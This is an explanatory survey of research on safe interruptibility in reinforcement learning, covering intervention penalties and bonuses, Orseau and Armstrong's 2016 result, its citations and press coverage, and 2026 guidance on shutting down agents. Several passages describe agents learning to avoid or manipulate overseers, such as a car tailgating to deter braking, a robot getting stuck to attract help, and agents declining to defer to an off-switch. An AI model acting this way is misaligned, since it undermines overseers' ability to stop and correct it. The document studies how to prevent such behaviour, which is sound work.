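$$C=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The penalty depends on the angle between the car's action and the human's, and ranges from 0 if they point the same way to 2 if they are opposite. The car learns to predict these penalties several steps ahead and subtracts them from the values it maximizes, so it learns to avoid takeovers instead of seeking them. A fixed penalty of 1 worked less well. People react late, so the car may already be doing the right thing by the time they take over. However, the angle ignores how strong each action is, so a car that brakes gently when the human brakes hard receives no penalty.

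### Does an override mark a mistake?

Luo and colleagues defend the penalty by assuming that the driver usually intervenes for a good reason. In their model, he takes over with probability β, typically 0.95, when the car's action is worse than his own by more than a margin δ. Otherwise he takes over with probability 1 − β. He judges the actions by a reference policy that may be better than his own driving. Under these and some further assumptions, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

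$$\min\{V^{*}-V^{\mathrm{ref}},\;V^{*}-V^{\mathrm{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V^exp is the value of the driver's own policy, V^ref is the value of the reference policy, and ϵ measures how often the learned policy departs from them. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains V^exp but not V^ref. A mediocre driver who recognizes good driving could therefore teach a car to drive better than they do.

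Luo and colleagues tested the assumption on simulated tasks with experts of varying skill. In some runs the expert intervened when the agent made a mistake, and in others at random. The table gives average scores, where 100 is the score of a near-optimal reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, interventions after mistakes | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
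| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

When interventions were linked to the agent's mistakes, an expert that scored about 20 on the walking task taught the agent to score 103, whereas HG-DAgger reached 12 with an equally weak expert. Random interventions did worse in all three tasks, as the defence implies. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time.

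Real people may not intervene as modeled. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They trained a separate agent on each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the humans'. The robot's actions just before people took over were about as good as its actions at other times. People tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for a while, so a penalty on its last action may fall on the wrong step. The protocol may partly explain this, because participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

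People's corrections also weren't reliably better than what the robot was about to do. The human's action was better in 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant, and 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. In a follow-up with four people and two tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This suggests that how well the penalty works depends heavily on who is supervising, though it doesn't refute the result with the peg, which came from a different task and an expert operator.

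Other researchers have tried to make the supervisor more predictable. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned, so its experiments follow a fixed procedure. The operator completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot explore after serious errors, and demonstrates the whole task again after five failures in a row. *UniIntervene++* uses a learned program to decide when to step in and keeps the human as a backup. The 2016 definition instead requires the agent to cope with any operator.

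### Rewarding the intervention instead

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus b, rather than a penalty, for every step that a person controls, to encourage it to explore what the person was trying to do. An ordinary learner would pass the bonus back to the steps that led to the intervention, so the robot would learn to get stuck so that someone would help it. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the step before the takeover would gain 0.45, and the one before that about 0.41.

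Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two sets of values. One set, Q_task, learns only from the task's reward. The other includes the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the first:

$$Q_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human in control}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\mathrm{task}}(s',a')$$

The bonus therefore affects the steps that the person controlled and, if the values are stored in a table, no earlier steps. Safe-Sarsa fixes the same part of the update. In a test of ordinary Q-learning on a 20-by-20 grid, using a single set of values spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two sets, it reached the goal.

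On real robots, Q-OIL raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over the methods it was compared with. In one task, two robot arms had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL also needed less help, with a person in control for 18 per cent of training steps rather than 25 per cent.

The bonus is supposed to lose its influence as interventions become rare. If people kept intervening at every opportunity, as the 2016 theorems allow, the robot would continue to receive the bonus, and its policy could stay biased towards what those people did.

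### When each aim is right

A penalty makes sense if the driver brakes because the car made an avoidable mistake, since the car can then avoid the penalty by driving better. Safe interruptibility makes sense if the braking has nothing to do with the car's choices, for instance because the driver is nervous at crossings or his shift is over. People fetched the warehouse robot because of the rain, so penalizing it for being fetched would only give it another reason to stay indoors.

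Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct, whereas Luo and colleagues use no task reward, so the agent learns only from the overrides. In their approach, as in the off-switch game, a person's decision to step in is evidence about what she wants.

Even when overrides do mark mistakes, the car is penalized for the override rather than the mistake, so a car that deters its driver from braking scores as well as one that drives carefully. Bob's car tailgated so that Adam wouldn't dare to brake, and it would have had even more reason to tailgate if it had also been penalized each time he braked. One compromise would be to have the driver record why he intervened, and penalize the car only for its own errors. But he would have to give the reason reliably, often just after an emergency.

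### Separate literatures

Reinforcement learning already used "interruption" in another sense. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options, which are sub-policies, such as "drive to the bridge", with rules for where they can start and when they end. The agent can interrupt its own option. On the way to the bridge, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and abandons the option if choosing again is better. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that this never lowers the expected reward, so the agent has no reason to resist. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, deals with interruptions that can reduce the agent's reward.

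Neither *Trial without Error* nor the papers on shielding, RLIF and Q-OIL cite Orseau and Armstrong. The omission is most surprising in *Trial without Error*, because the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, helped fund it, Jan Leike commented on a draft, and the paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda.

Robotics researchers did cite *Trial without Error*. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) cites it as an example of "learning from interventions", which it treats as a separate category, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still lists it in its references. *Trial without Error* offered these researchers a procedure for training a robot, whereas the 2016 paper offered a property to prove. The drone study by Conrad and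 colleagues, which draws on the 2016 formalism, lists safe interruptibility and human-in-the-loop learning as separate areas of research.

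## Who cited the result and for what purpose

The papers that introduced shielding, RLIF and Q-OIL don't cite Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper. Of the papers that do, some prove something new about safe interruptibility, while others only mention the 2016 paper among related work. Each counts as one citation, so even an exact total wouldn't show how many people worked on the idea.

### Citation counts

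No dated citation count has been found for the 2016 paper or the off-switch game. An undated snapshot from a citation aggregator lists 28 citations for the 2017 multi-agent paper and 5 for its 2018 successor. No second source confirms these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

If 28 citations is about right, it is a modest number. The Emerging Technology Observatory, in *AI safety*, reports that AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations when they have an author at an American organization, compared with 35.5 for China and 32.3 for Germany. The multi-agent paper is older than all of these articles, so it has had longer to collect citations. But a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, so the multi-agent paper could fall below the average and still have more citations than most.

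Rankless' *Laurent Orseau*, a profile based on data from the OpenAlex database, lists 265 citations for 17 papers, counting only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. It has no separate figure for the 2016 paper, which can therefore have at most 265 citations of this kind. The profile gives the same three topics, with the same numbers, for Orseau's own papers and for the papers that cite them, probably because of an error in how the site generates its text. Its statement that papers on reinforcement learning in robotics often cite him is therefore weak evidence of mainstream interest.

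### A sample of citing papers

The table groups the nine formal papers from the preceding sections that cite Orseau and Armstrong by what they did with the result. It leaves out forum posts, Möhn's notebook and Åslund's thesis. A paper counts as an extension if it changes the definition of safe interruptibility or proves something about it, as a use if it applies the formalism, and as a mention if it only names the result as background.

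| Paper | Year | Venue or field | Group | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2017 (preprint 2016) | IJCAI | Berkeley | Mention |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | 2017 | NIPS | EPFL | Extension |
| *Enter the Matrix* | 2017 | Preprint | Other | Mention |
| Wängberg and colleagues | 2017 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Other | Mention |
| Leike and colleagues | 2017 | Preprint | DeepMind | Use |
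| Åslund and colleagues | 2018 | Preprint | EPFL | Extension |
| Langlois and Everitt | 2021 | AAAI | DeepMind | Extension |
| Conrad and colleagues | 2026 | Aerospace engineering | Other | Use |
| Thorstad | 2026 | Philosophy | Other | Mention |

Extensions probably make up a much smaller share of all the papers that cite the 2016 result than of this sample, because a search for follow-up work finds extensions more easily than passing mentions.

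Five of the nine papers come from DeepMind, Berkeley or EPFL. None comes from the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI, although Orseau and Armstrong list both as Armstrong's affiliations in the original paper.

The circle of researchers looks smaller if we count people instead of institutions. Tom Everitt is an author of three of the nine papers and El Mahdi El Mhamdi of two others, and these five include all three extensions. Conrad and colleagues are the only researchers in the sample outside the five groups who apply the 2016 formalism.

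Five of the nine papers appeared by the end of 2017, one in 2018, one in 2021 and two in 2026.

Membership in the circle isn't always clear. Wängberg and colleagues don't come from any of the five groups, but they include Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) reported that another paper from Hutter's group was based on results from a MIRIx workshop, one of a series MIRI supported. Counting Wängberg and colleagues as part of the circle raises its share to six of nine.

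Three of the nine papers appeared at IJCAI, NIPS and AAAI, which are all large general conferences. NIPS gave the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues the keywords "Reinforcement Learning and Planning" and "Multi-Agent RL", and none about safety. A few people had brought the problem to mainstream conferences, so the venues are not evidence that mainstream researchers had taken it up.

*Enter the Matrix* is the hardest paper to classify. Riedl and Harrison take up the problem posed in 2016 but solve it with a simulation instead of the interruption scheme, so on a strict reading they only mention the earlier result. They also misdescribe it, writing that the method depends on a new parameter in the Q-learning equation that has to change slowly enough. The parameter θ does have to change slowly, but it belongs to the interruption operator, which decides whose action the agent takes. The theorem's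 main point is that the Q-learning equation stays the same.

Any tally by affiliation also depends on where people look for papers. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 catalogue of research on making very powerful AI safe, found most of its papers by asking safety organizations for lists and by reading review articles. A commenter pointed out that it included one paper on robustness but not another by the same first author from the same year, which had four times as many citations. He said the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind.

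The catalogue lists 92 technical papers in conventional formats for 2019. Of these, 73 (79 per cent) came from the 17 organizations that the compilers considered at least partly focused on safety. For 2020, the share was 50 of 82 (61 per cent). These organizations include DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and a Berkeley centre, but not EPFL. Compared with these shares, five of nine isn't unusually concentrated for safety research. But the compilers aimed for complete coverage only of the safety organizations, so their figures probably overstate the concentration.

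### Influence without a citation

The catalogue's compilers warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Safe interruptibility poses a further problem because people can benefit from the mathematics without needing the paper.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot arm with an off-policy critic because she wants to reuse old data. An operator sometimes takes over the arm, but the critic already provides the protection that Safe-Sarsa adds to Sarsa. The engineer might cite the paper that introduced her algorithm, or Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof that Q-learning converges, but she has no reason to cite Orseau and Armstrong.

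Her work is evidence that a common technique solves part of the problem, but it doesn't show that engineers recognize the problem, and it would be wrong to count her as someone who took up interruptibility. She never asked whether the arm was learning to avoid its operator, and she might switch to an on-policy algorithm next year without noticing that she had lost anything.

Orseau and Armstrong's work has also influenced some papers through other papers. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reuses the off-switch grid, and *Discovering Agents* redraws the model that Langlois and Everitt built partly from the 2016 interruption operator. A count of direct citations would miss this influence unless the two papers also cite the original.

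### Reading lists and textbooks

A Cambridge reading group called Engineering Safe AI assigned the multi-agent paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues for one meeting and listed the 2016 paper as a further reference. The group wanted to introduce people to existing research and eventually have them contribute to it.

*AI safety interventions*, a list on an online forum, puts Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper under its own heading and describes it as a "theoretical framework for shutdown indifference". Safe reinforcement learning and shielding have separate headings and references. The person who compiled the list evidently saw safe interruptibility as part of the shutdown problem rather than as a method for keeping a learning agent within safe limits. For safe reinforcement learning, the list cites a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, which appeared too early to include the 2016 paper.

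Citations in textbooks would be stronger evidence of mainstream acceptance, because textbooks are meant to cover what every student should know. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) and the multi-agent textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) could both have covered the results. A 2025 survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, could have discussed the multi-agent version. It is unclear whether any of the three cites the 2016 or 2017 paper, so they aren't evidence either way.

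A student could derive the Q-learning result from a textbook that never mentions interruptions. The student would only have to imagine that an operator chooses some of the actions an off-policy agent learns from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), published in the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies*, gives two reasons why an AI agent might not defer to people in the way the off-switch game predicts. First, the agent might not value learning, in which case the information in the human's choice would give it no reason to wait. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

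These are objections to a claim about rational choice, which philosophers can assess without knowing how Q-learning works. They have less to dispute in the 2016 theorems, which prove that the Q-values converge under the stated conditions, though they could still question whether an agent ought to ignore interruptions. This may be one reason philosophers have engaged more with the game, although two or three articles are too few to establish a pattern.

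### The big red button

The 2016 paper reached many more people through the press. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Stuart Armstrong*, over 100 media articles have mentioned his work with DeepMind on interruptibility. In its newsletter, MIRI listed seven outlets that had covered the paper by June 2016, including BBC News, Newsweek and Computerworld, and called the coverage "often hyperbolic".

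Journalists wrote about "Google's big red button", a description that El Mhamdi and colleagues call misleading, citing three newspaper items. The phrase came from Orseau and Armstrong, who say in their abstract that an operator may sometimes have to "press the big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions. They assume the button exists and ask what the agent will learn after people have pressed it many times, but the headlines gave the impression that Google had invented a way to stop a machine.

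Armstrong also presented the work as useful for ordinary machine learning. In the Future of Humanity Institute's press release, he said that interruptibility "has applications for many current agents", especially when they shouldn't learn from particular experiences during training. An engineer might want this for a robot that spends a day in a badly lit test room, even if nobody worries that the robot will resist shutdown. This idea was less exciting than the red button, and none of the works in the sample that use or extend the result develops it in this general form.

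*How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, the EPFL article about the multi-agent paper, contains both careful explanation and exaggeration. Rachid Guerraoui explains that the challenge is to prevent an interruption from changing how the robot learns, not to stop the robot. Yet he also says that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention", which isn't true of the Q-learning agent in the 2016 theorem. Alexandre Maurer, another of the researchers, says that safe interruptibility can work however complicated the system is, and that they could use it with the Terminator, but their proofs cover only agents that store their values in tables.

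The article also gets the 2016 method wrong. It says the warehouse robot's reward would be weighted by the chance of rain, to give the robot more incentive to go outside. Orseau and Armstrong leave the rewards unchanged, so they don't need to know the chance of an interruption. Weighting the reward could work in principle. If people fetched the robot on half its trips, doubling the reward for the other half would restore the average. But somebody would have to know how often it rains, and the correction would be wrong as soon as that changed.

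### What people now mean by interruptibility

El Mhamdi and colleagues, who worked on the definition, distinguished between interruptible agents and safely interruptible ones. They call an agent interruptible if it chooses its actions through the interruption operator. They note that this is easy to achieve because the operator can make any policy interruptible. The agent is safely interruptible only if the interruptions don't spoil what it learns.

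Others soon used the term "safe interruptibility" more broadly. Leike and colleagues describe it as the problem of designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", and treat it as an instance of the red button problem. Their description also includes agents that plan ahead to avoid the button, a case that Orseau and Armstrong's theorems don't cover.

By 2026, people who write rules for AI agents had given the word "interruptibility" a practical meaning. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on a set of safety research priorities that followed a meeting in Singapore that May. They also produced guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, which includes interruptibility as one of ten principles. In the guidance, the word means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the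 means of doing so.

Under the guidance, developers should keep the shutdown mechanism outside the part of the system that does the agent's reasoning, and operators should have options between letting an agent run and shutting it down. A framework from IBM, for instance, starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or stop it with a button.

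In this sense, interruptibility is mostly a property of the software and equipment around the agent, whereas the 2016 definition concerns the policy the agent learns. A system can have either property without the other. The Sarsa agent in the two-state example obeys every press, so an operator might consider it perfectly interruptible, but it isn't safely interruptible. A Q-learning agent with the 2016 schedule is safely interruptible, but the schedule lets some presses fail, which breaks the requirement that people can stop the agent at any point.

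Reversal is new relative to Orseau and Armstrong's model, in which an interruption changes what the agent does next but can't undo what it has already done. Being able to undo actions matters more for an agent that can delete files or send payments than for a robot that an operator can steer back indoors. The rule against tampering is closer to the subject of the off-switch game, but the rule requires a barrier that the agent can't remove, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when the agent would choose to leave the switch working.

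The Singapore guidance's explanation of interruptibility refers to laws, government frameworks and company practices, but not to the 2016 definition. Unfamiliarity with the formal work probably doesn't fully explain the omission, since Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", was on the steering committee. The convergence theorems offer little practical help because they cover tabular agents that keep learning as people interrupt them, while most of the companies' agents are language models that people stop mid-task.

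Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), who test web-browsing agents, use "interruptible" in yet another way. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, they call an agent interruptible if it can cope with a user who changes a request halfway through, for example by adding a requirement, correcting a mistake or withdrawing a condition. They describe existing research on interruptible agents as "remarkably sparse", and the earlier work on interruptions they discuss in their introduction concerns language tasks, not reinforcement learning.

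The researchers built their test, InterruptBench, from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. An agent first carries out the original request without interruption, so that the researchers know how many steps it takes. They then replay the attempt, insert the user's new message 60 per cent of the way through by default, and let the agent continue from there. The message doesn't reset the website or the agent, so the agent's earlier clicks and form entries remain in effect.

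Each message contains information that changes the correct answer. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks if it received the message and 22 if it didn't. Mistral Large 3 completed 36 with the message and 14 without it. In tasks where the user corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded if they didn't receive the correction.

In Zou and colleagues' tests, a good agent has to change its goal when interrupted, whereas a safely interruptible agent keeps the goal it had. A web agent could meet both requirements by following a user's correction without learning to avoid users who make corrections. The tests use models that have already finished training, so they measure only whether an agent follows corrections.
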